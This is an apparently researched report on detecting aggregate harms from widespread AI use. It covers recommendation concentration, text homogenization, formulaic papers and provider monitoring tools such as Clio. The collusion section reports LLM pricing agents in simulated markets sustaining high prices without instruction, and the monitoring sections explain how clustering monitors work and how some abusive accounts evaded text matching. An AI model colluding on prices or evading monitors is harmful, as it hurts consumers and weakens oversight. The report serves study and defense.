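| Seller | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
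| Share of recommendations (%) | 45 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | |
| Share squared | 2,025 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 2,700 |

Eight sellers with equal shares of 12.5% would give an index of 1,250. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal sellers that would be just as concentrated, which here is 3.7 instead of 8. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

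The assistant's recommendations affect only part of the market. If the assistant guides a fifth of all purchases and the other buyers divide their purchases equally among the sellers, seller A's share of total sales is 19%, not 45%, and the index for the market is 1,308, barely above 1,250. The same recommendations would affect the market far more if most people shopped through the assistant.

A high index may also be harmless, because one watch may really be the best for most people. If the shares move after changes that should not matter, that is better evidence of distortion. A provider can test for this by shuffling the order of the products and removing the badges. Before releasing a new version of its model, it can also ask the old and new versions the same shopping questions to see which sellers would suddenly lose their customers. These tests need enough repetitions, because small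 samples make the index too high. With eight equally likely sellers, 20 recommendations give an average index of about 1,690.

### High prices without an agreement

Shop owners can reasonably ask an assistant what to charge. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) began the study of language models that set prices for competing sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 agents run two competing firms for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. The agents could not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination, but they soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level.

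*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four firms and four models, the cheapest from each of four providers. In each of 200 rounds, every agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which no firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.33. Each firm would have earned 0.08 a round at that price and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. Keeping prices that high is hard because a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have earned 0.34.

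Lee measured collusion as the part of the extra monopoly profit that the firms captured, (π − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08), where π is their average profit. The results are averages over 20 runs of each market:

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
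| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Instead of competing, the GPT firms charged so much that customers stopped buying, which hurt both the firms and their customers. A provider that looked only at profit would therefore misjudge the harm to consumers, so it needs to look at prices too. Using several models did not reliably reduce collusion, since the market pairing Gemini and Claude was the most collusive. The market with one model of each kind was far more competitive, but that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

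Every firm using Gemini started at exactly 3.00 in every run, and every firm using Claude started at 2.50, so sellers with the same model began at the same price without any contact. Prices then fell, but after about 30 rounds, firms using either model cut their prices only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. High prices seem to have lasted partly because the agents mostly stopped reacting, so a search for threats or retaliation would miss much of the problem.

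The evidence from real markets covers pricing software but not AI assistants. Lee cites a study of German gas stations, where profit margins rose in places with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A provider can check for the same pattern by grouping pricing requests by trade and town, then comparing the markups its model suggests where one seller asks with those where several competitors do. The provider cannot calculate Lee's measure, because nobody knows the exact competitive price outside a simulation.

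### What a provider could log

| What to record | What to calculate | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Seller recommended, by type of product | Each seller's share and the HHI | Demand concentrating on a few sellers |
| Advice to different users on the same question and day | Agreement beyond chance, converted to r | Correlated decisions |
| Suggested price, stated cost, trade and place | Average markup, and the spread among competitors | Prices drifting upward |
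| Time of each order an agent places | Variance of orders per minute, divided by the mean | Actions bunched in time |

Agreement needs a correction for chance whenever one answer is more common than the other. If a model recommends buying 95% of the time, two unrelated answers agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²), so 91% agreement would be very weak evidence of correlation.

A provider can measure bunching by dividing the variance of its agents' orders per minute by the mean. Suppose the agents place 3,900 stock orders during a 390-minute trading day, an average of ten a minute. If the orders are independent and the rate is steady, the variance is also about ten and the ratio is about 1. If 1,000 of the orders go out in the first minute because many users scheduled a task for the opening, the ratio rises to about 250. Human traders are also busiest around the opening, so the provider should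 compare each minute with the same minute on other days.

A provider sees what its own agents buy, but when it only gives advice, the provider has to estimate how many people follow that advice, as with the appeals letters. It also sees only its own users. Zhang's three models came from different companies and still agreed almost completely, so each company could find a modest number of buy recommendations in its own logs while the market received all of them at once. Finding the total would require figures from several providers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body of financial authorities, has identified indicators for monitoring the adoption of AI and counts market correlations among the possible dangers of that adoption. Its June 2026 consultation, summarized in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026),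 proposes 12 practices for individual financial institutions adopting AI.

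## Measuring pollution of information

Information pollution occurs when many texts together reduce the quality or variety of a body of writing, or people's trust in it. It can come from automated accounts that produce text for search engines, or from thousands of people who each use an AI assistant to write something that is acceptable on its own.

Suppose a website has 1,000 gardening guides, 50 of which contain a serious mistake, and volunteers use AI to add another 1,000. If 50 of the new guides are also wrong, the site's error rate stays at 5%, but readers have twice as many guides to search. If the new guides repeat the advice in a few old ones, readers learn almost nothing from them. If 150 of the new guides are wrong, the site's error rate doubles to 10%. The number of guides doubles in all three cases, so volume, sameness and error need separate measurements.

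### Estimating the share of AI-assisted text

Researchers often start by estimating what share of a collection of documents was written with AI. Programs that judge documents one at a time make mistakes, and wrongly flagging a document can harm an honest writer. Corpus-level estimation avoids this by using word frequencies to estimate the share across the whole collection.

Take a word that appears in 1% of the texts people write alone and in 10% of AI-assisted texts. If nobody used AI, 1% of the collection would contain the word, and if everybody did, 10% would. Let h be the human frequency, a the AI frequency, q the frequency in the collection and s the AI share. Then q = (1 − s)h + sa, which gives:

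s = (q − h) / (a − h)

If 2.8% of the collection contains the word, the AI share is (2.8 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 20%.

In a collection of 1,000 texts, 200 would then be AI-assisted. The word would appear in 20 of these and in eight of the 800 human texts. Anyone who treated the word as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse eight writers and miss 180 AI-assisted texts, yet the estimate for the collection would be correct. A precise estimate requires a lot of text. With 1,000 texts, chance alone can move the estimate by about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about one point for 100,000.

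The method assumes that researchers know h and a. They can measure h in texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they can measure a by having models write or edit similar texts. Both values can go out of date. Suppose the true AI share stays at 20%, but a new model uses the word in only 5% of its texts. The word's frequency in the collection falls to 1.8%, and the formula with the old values gives an AI share of 9%. If people instead pick up the word from AI and h rises to 2%, the formula gives 29%.

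The value of *a* also depends on which models researchers choose and what they ask them to write. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, which estimated the AI share at 35% and 18%. A provider could do better for its own model by counting how often the word appears in the texts that users actually request, and it could repeat the count after every update.

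### What the estimates show

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by September 2024, AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings.

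For complaints, the method estimated 1.5% even before ChatGPT existed, which indicates its error. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 but only to 17.7% a year later. AI adoption may have slowed, or text from newer models may have become harder to recognize, which would lower the estimate just as a fall in *a* does.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated how many biomedical abstracts were written with AI help, without needing sample AI texts. They adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They projected how many abstracts would contain each word in 2024, based on word frequencies in 2021 and 2022, and compared this with the actual number. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts,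 so at least that many were written with AI help if nothing else changed the word's use.

Combining words raises this lower bound. A set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights," gave 13.4%, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. The researchers put the lower bound at 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. A new research topic is an unlikely explanation, because the words that surged in 2024 were almost all matters of style, unlike the words that surged during the pandemic, such as "respiratory."

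Holzwarth and two members of that team have since turned the lower bound into an estimate. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these," compared with an expected 33%. A third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so even if all of them now do, the AI-assisted share must be at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%. The researchers then looked for a set of words so large that nearly every AI-assisted text would contain at least one, which brings the bound close to the true share.

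This method gives 31% for abstracts in 2024, more than twice the earlier lower bound. The choice of method therefore explains much of the difference between the two studies. For full papers, the estimate rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, and reached 89% in December 2025.

The new method is sensitive to the projected human frequency. In 2025, 95% of UK papers contained at least one word from the set used to compare countries. If 91% would have done so without AI, as in 2022, the AI share is 44%, but if 93% would have, it is only 29%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 28% after allowing for the earlier trend, with a standard error of seven percentage points. Projections from 2018–2022 also become less reliable every year, as people imitate AI's style or deliberately avoid it.

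### Why a high share is not pollution

An AI share of 89% does not mean that 89% of papers are worse, because a sound paper whose author used AI to correct the grammar counts the same as one whose author used it to invent the results. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) quotes Andrew Gray of University College London, who warned that detection tools cannot distinguish fully generated text from text that AI only polished.

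Some of the use is clearly helpful. In 2025 the AI share was 37% for papers from countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for those from other countries. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in complaints from areas with fewer college graduates, where people may have found it harder to complain before. These figures measure how widely people use AI, not whether the writing has become more uniform or less accurate.

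### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that access to AI ideas made stories less varied as a group. In the experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. Individually, though, stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by people who worked alone and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, and the least creative writers gained the most.

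To compare the stories, the researchers used a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are and is near 1 for very similar texts. With these scores multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. The scores of the stories people wrote alone covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these shifts amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

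AI help for writers benefits someone who reads a single story but reduces the variety for someone who reads them all. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Like Hardin's herdsmen, each writer gains from an action that harms the group.

Later studies also found less variety in work produced by AI or with its help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes research in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined earlier experiments and found that ideas from people with AI help were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect. But only six of the 127 results it collected concerned diversity. Most of the research had judged each person's work separately, so it could not have found a loss that appears only in the group.

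### How alike the models' answers are

Using different models may not give writers much more varied help. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. For 79% of the requests, on average, answers from the same model had a mean similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described it as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

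In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to the comparison behind these figures. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

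The critics also relabeled the metaphors in some of the original data. They found the river metaphor for time in 90% of answers and the weaving metaphor in 3%. The answers are still very concentrated, but human answers might be too, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

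Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in an existing collection. They gave 23 models 390 requests in 13 languages and compared the results with what people had written in reply to the same requests. All three studies used the same embedding program, so their scores are roughly comparable:

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
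|---|---|---|
| Models, unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people, same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different models, same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| One model asked repeatedly, same request | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Different models' answers seem to be more alike than different people's, but the gap in similarity is only 0.09. The human score is based on about three answers per request, and in Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. When all the model answers come from a single model, the gap is about 0.20. Davey and colleagues consider this comparison relevant because people hear from many other people but often consult the same model.

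A provider can reduce the sameness somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good. These experiments also don't account for users who add their own details or rewrite the answer, which will make the published texts more varied than the model's output.

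### Formulaic papers from one health survey

In medical research, the first sign of trouble was a sudden rise in the number of similar papers. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 people every two years and publishes their health data for anyone to use. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link one factor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

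A reviewer who saw one such paper might find nothing wrong with it. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If many teams each test one factor that has no real effect, about one in 20 will still get a significant result. A team that tests many factors can correct for this by applying a stricter standard, but separate teams that test one factor each see no need to. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression. When they corrected the results as if one team had run all 28 tests, only 13 remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, since teams that found no link may not have published.

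The growth in these papers could reflect the dataset's popularity. To check this, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted papers that linked the same factor to the same condition as another paper. They found 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, a 17-fold rise, while the number of NHANES papers only doubled. If researchers had picked their topics at random, twice as many papers would have produced about four times as many duplicates. The search relied partly on a list of topics from earlier work on suspect papers, which may exaggerate the increase.

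Duplicates can also spread errors. Three papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. A more thorough analysis of NHANES data found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough one had two. A reader who judged the evidence by the number of papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

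Neither study shows how many of the papers' authors used AI. The timing suggests that AI helped, but free software for extracting NHANES data also makes such papers easier to produce. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, organizations that sell manuscripts to researchers, may be involved. The published totals don't show how many papers came from a coordinated campaign by a mill and how many came from uncoordinated use by researchers who independently had the same idea.

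The flood has made publishers more suspicious of this kind of research. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note reports that similar manuscripts were overwhelming some journals' processes. According to Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have announced they will no longer consider studies based only on NHANES. 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year for being simple queries of public data, and that over 3,000 of them used NHANES. The CDC (2026), the US health agency that runs NHANES, acknowledged the concerns but left oversight to researchers and their publishers.

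A provider could notice such a surge months before the papers appear. If 28 people ask its assistant to test different factors for depression in NHANES, the provider knows how many tests they ran, including those that found nothing, while journal editors see only the results that authors submit.

### Model collapse

AI-written text can also harm future models through model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a rare phrase appears in one of 100 human texts, and a model trained on them uses it at the same rate. If the model writes 100 new texts, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none contains the phrase. In that case, a second model trained only on the new texts would have no examples of the phrase.

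The danger is smaller if developers keep the human texts and add the new ones, because the second model can still learn the phrase from the original. But old texts contain no new human ideas, and developers will find it harder to collect new human writing as more people write with AI. Schaeffer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to collect human metaphors.

### Measurements that would show damage

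To find out whether errors are increasing, experts could fact-check a random sample of texts from each year and record the serious mistakes. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of texts with serious mistakes would take about 1,050 texts from each year. The checkers should also record how many people read or cite each text, because one error in a widely read text can mislead more people than many errors in texts with few readers.

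Measuring sameness requires comparing texts with older ones of the same type, length and topic. Average similarity is not enough, because it can rise when writers adopt the same style but keep their own ideas. A clearer method is to label the ideas and calculate the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety that Schaeffer and colleagues also used. If 80% of a collection's stories share one plot and 20 other plots account for 1% each, the collection has 21 plots but is about as varied as one with three equally common plots. A fall in this measure would show less variety in ideas even if the total number of plots stayed the same.

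Extra texts do harm if people need longer to find what they are looking for. Researchers could give volunteers the same kinds of questions every year and record how long they take to find a correct answer in the collection and how often they fail. If better search tools keep these figures steady, the extra texts may be doing readers little harm, though reviewers may still have more work.

Readers and editors show a loss of trust when they reject a whole category of work. A publisher that rejects all studies based on one dataset could still send a random sample of them for full review. The share that passed would show how much sound research the rule excludes.

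To link any of this damage to AI, researchers would also need to compare fields or journals where AI use grew quickly with similar ones where it grew slowly. If errors rose equally in both, AI would be an unlikely cause. Even a clear difference would not show which provider's model was involved.

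## Grouping requests across many users

To measure any of these harms, a provider has to know how many conversations concern the same thing, such as an appeals office, a stock or a health survey. Users don't label their conversations, and a large provider receives millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read. Providers therefore use software to sort conversations with similar content into groups called clusters. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system in detail, including the instructions it gives to language models. By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

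### From conversations to clusters

An analyst can use Clio without a list of topics to look for. This helps detect aggregate harm, because nobody can list in advance every office, website or market that AI use might strain.

First, a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, usually what the user wants, in at most two sentences and without names. A long exchange about one man's disability benefit might become "write a letter contesting a decision about benefits." Clio also records other attributes, called facets, such as the language and the number of messages.

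Next, another program turns each summary into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers. A method called k-means then places k centers among the embeddings and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It moves each center to the average of its cluster and repeats the assigning and moving until the clusters stop changing. Two appellants can end up in the same cluster even if they described their problems in different words.

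A more capable model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the name fits the first set but not the second. Because there can be thousands of clusters, the model also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories, merges near-duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. Letters contesting benefits decisions might go under "help with government paperwork," which might itself go under "writing assistance." Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, and color the map by cluster size or growth.

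The number of clusters, k, affects what Tamkin and colleagues can find. Suppose 100 conversations in a sample of a million are about letters to the appeals office. With 10,000 clusters, the average cluster has 100 conversations, so the letters may well get their own. With 1,000 clusters, they would probably share one with other complaints. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the sample size but keep the values secret, because someone running many accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

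### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, the researchers had a model write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was similar in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful or unethical topics. The researchers think the drop was partly because the model was evasive about such topics, which also made the test conversations worse.

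Staff also checked real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some requests.

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but they don't show that Clio can find a small topic or count it correctly. The 20 test categories averaged 974 conversations each, or 5% of the total. A topic that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 is 500 times rarer.

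Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Of this, $45 went on the first step, in which a model reads every conversation. If a provider had 7 million conversations a week, 700 of them about the appeals office, analyzing them all would cost about $3,400 a week, which a large company can easily afford. A sample of 100,000 would cost only $49 but would contain about ten of the relevant conversations. A 20% rise in letters would add only two to that count, which would be hard to detect because chance alone often changes it by three.

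### Search-engine text and other cases

Clio has found misuse that checks on single conversations missed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked Claude for keywords on the same topic for search engine optimization (writing web pages so that they rank high in search results). None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that a network of automated accounts was producing spam, and removed the network.

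In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content but generally does not remove an account for a single violation. It removed these because they were acting together. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied the format of their requests enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

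Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected unfamiliar risks. Before the 2024 US elections, a model first picked out conversations that related even loosely to US politics, and Clio clustered only those. Screening first would also suit small topics like the appeals letters. If one conversation in 1,000 is about public benefits and a tenth of those concern the appeals office, screening for benefits makes the letters 10% of the sample instead of 0.01%. Using a model to screen every conversation costs nearly as much as summarizing them all, but a search for words such as "appeal" and "benefits" is much cheaper and might find most of the letters.

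In the cases that ended in removals, investigators used the cluster as a lead and found the evidence of wrongdoing in the accounts. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone, since it may include innocent users.

### A cluster with nothing wrong in it

If the appeals letters got their own cluster, an analyst might see something like this:

| Help write letters contesting benefits decisions | January | June |
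|---|---|---|
| Conversations a week | 700 | 980 |
| Different accounts | 685 | 960 |
| Most conversations from one account | 3 | 3 |
| Average concern score, from 1 (harmless) to 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Like the cluster for search-engine keywords, this one has many accounts, one topic and no violations. But an investigator who checked the accounts would find 960 people with decisions to contest, and would close the case.

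The problem appears only when someone compares the count with the office's capacity. At five letters for every seven conversations, the provider's users sent 500 letters a week in January and 700 in June. Including the 500 a week that the provider cannot see, the total grew from 1,000 to 1,200, which is more than the office can handle.

An analyst looking for dangerous clusters might never open one made up of individually harmless requests, because Clio's concern score comes from a model that rates how harmful each conversation seems. One chart in the Clio paper omits clusters with an average score below 1.75 for readability. A provider that wants to find aggregate harm should also sort clusters by growth and by number of different accounts, then ask who has to deal with the results.

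The number of conversations matters more than their share of the total. If the letters and the provider's total usage both grew by 40% between January and June, the letters would still be one conversation in 10,000, and a chart of their share would stay flat while the office fell behind.

Another problem is that Clio's summaries omit names, so letters to different offices would probably fall into one cluster, which could hide an overload at one of them. But the instruction to leave out names applies only to open-ended answers. A provider could add a multiple-choice question that lists the main public offices, which would identify the recipient without naming the appellant.

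### Summaries of summaries

Clusters show how many conversations resemble each other, but not what they amount to together. Sumers and colleagues use hierarchical summarization, in which a language model looks for a pattern across many interactions. The model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) so that hundreds of summaries fit into one request. The full interactions would not fit, because a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. The model then writes a report on the overall pattern of use, rates how harmful it may be and cites interactions for a person to check.

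The researchers' main example is a click farm, an operation that repeatedly clicks on online advertisements so that advertisers pay for interest that does not exist. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, and a summary of that one interaction would look the same in both cases. A report on several hundred interactions could show that the user does nothing except click on advertisements.

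Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the use was harmful. These ratings allow for minor flaws and cover only the first step. The reports on overall use contain more inference and are harder to check, though reviewers found them highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions did not specifically describe them.

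The system usually covers one user at a time, so a report on someone making an appeal would describe a single letter. A provider could combine all the interactions that concern one office, but a model given hundreds of summaries of reasonable appeals would probably not flag a problem. A simple count of the appeals to that office would be more useful.

### How the wording of a question changes the results

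In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use Clio to study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and the number of conversations in each.

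The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Appealing a benefits decision is one such task. The group also found that users usually adapted Claude's text before using it. If appellants do the same, their letters will differ, and the office may not notice that many came from the same assistant.

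The other two groups published early results. Oxford researchers found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

All these findings depend on Claude's judgments, and a poorly worded question can put conversations in categories that misrepresent them. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not because every new set of results needed a privacy review.

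They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations. But WildChat's users turn to AI more for casual and creative purposes than Claude's do, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had led to misleading descriptions.

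One common mistake is to ask a question that does not apply to every conversation. The appendix gives the invented example of asking about users' attitudes to running. The model has to give an answer for every user, so it may infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit and therefore dislikes running. A provider concerned about aggregate harm could make the same mistake by asking which shared resource each conversation strains. The model would find a strained resource in every recipe and homework question. Allowing "none" as an answer reduces this problem.

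Cluster descriptions can also be exaggerated. Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behavior clearly, which helps staff find real misuse but makes ordinary behavior sound worse. For example, the model may describe help with a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice." A manager who saw that label on the appeals cluster might decide to refuse legitimate requests.

The accuracy figures from the original tests are little reassurance here. Anthropic notes that they apply to questions about a conversation's topic, not to judgments about how Claude behaved or how users felt. Asking who will receive a letter is closer to the tested questions than asking whether the letter will do harm.

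### Finding topics and counting them

Even accurate clusters are a poor way to measure growth. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, partly because the model words its summaries differently each time. Suppose that one week all 980 conversations about appeals are in one cluster, and the next week 600 are in "write appeal letters" and 380 in "explain benefits decisions." An analyst who compared the original cluster with "write appeal letters" would see a drop of 39%, although the total is still 980. Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster, but about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks about a lease and then about an appeal, Clio may not count the appeal.

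Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to explore what a category contains. A provider could use clusters to discover that people are writing appeals letters, then ask a model the same yes-or-no question about every conversation each week.

This count will contain errors too, and they matter most for small topics. Suppose the model recognizes all 700 conversations about the appeals office but wrongly counts one in 10,000 of the provider's other 7 million. The count would then include about 700 false matches, for a total of 1,400. If the real number rises by 40% to 980, the total rises by only 20% to 1,680. Authorized staff could check a random sample of the matches to estimate how many are false, then correct the count.

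OpenAI uses fixed categories for Signals, its public statistics on how people use ChatGPT. It took a random sample of 100,000 conversations for each month from July 2024 to December 2025 and had a model assign the messages to predefined labels, according to its *Download data and methodology*. Fixed labels make months easy to compare, but even the most detailed ones are general work activities, so letters to the appeals office would probably share a label with many other kinds of writing. OpenAI tested its labels against human judgments on WildChat, so their accuracy could differ for real ChatGPT messages.

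Microsoft's study of business use, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), classified 175,274 prompts sent to its M365 Copilot assistant in one week of February 2026, and more than 5 million from a 114-day period in 2025. The researchers worked in an "eyes-off" environment and, after a privacy review, exported only anonymized totals and percentages. Their work shows that a provider can look for patterns in business traffic as well as in personal conversations.

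*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google researchers with a stricter privacy guarantee. The system groups conversations and extracts keywords from each cluster, while limiting how much any single conversation can affect the results. That limit should do little to weaken detection of aggregate harm, which never depends on a single conversation. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) reports that the system still produced meaningful results when the team compared it with a less private one modeled on Clio.

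### What grouping misses

Like simpler counts of conversations, clusters do not show whether an appellant sent the letter, whether the office was already behind, or how many people used a rival's assistant.

Grouping also works poorly for rare patterns. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio cannot find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. This limit matters for aggregate harm too, because a number of requests that is large for the recipient can be tiny for the provider. The curl project struggled with about eight vulnerability reports a week in April 2026. Even if every report came from a different conversation with the same assistant, that would be about one in a million of the 7 million weekly conversations in the example. Those eight would never form a separate cluster. To protect small recipients, a provider would have to search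 for them by name, so someone would first have to put them on a list.

Much business use is missing. The published results from Clio, including the 2026 pilot, exclude business customers and anyone who uses Claude through the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. For safety investigations, Anthropic also analyzes some API traffic, but it leaves out certain accounts, such as trusted organizations with zero data retention agreements, under which it does not keep the content of requests. Signals excludes business messages, users who opted out of training on their data, and people who say they are under 18. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its figures understate use at work and in education as a result.

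These exclusions could hide most of an overload. Suppose 300 people a week use a charity's tool to write appeals, all generated by the provider's model. If the charity has a zero data retention agreement, none of those appeals will appear in the provider's clusters.

Both companies have begun to look for patterns in these customers' traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explained that OpenAI's safety checks for these customers had judged each interaction separately. It announced Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. The customer can store the content on its own systems, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

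Anthropic began requiring customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep data for 30 days, because serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, describes an alternative that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated checks look for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and alert the customer directly.

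Neither system would raise an alert about the charity's tool, because helping people appeal is not misuse. But similar software could count the letters to each office and return only the weekly totals. The provider could add these to its own figures and estimate the load on each office without reading anyone's letter. It would also need to store the totals for longer than the conversations, because 30 days of data covers only about four weeks. At 2% growth a week, the number of letters would rise by only 6% from the first week to the fourth.

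## What fraud detection teaches

Banks, social networks and drug wholesalers also have to look for harm in combined activity, because the acts that make up a fraud often look ordinary individually. Their methods show how to add up acts across many people and companies. The history of opioid sales in the United States shows that a company can have these totals and still not act on them.

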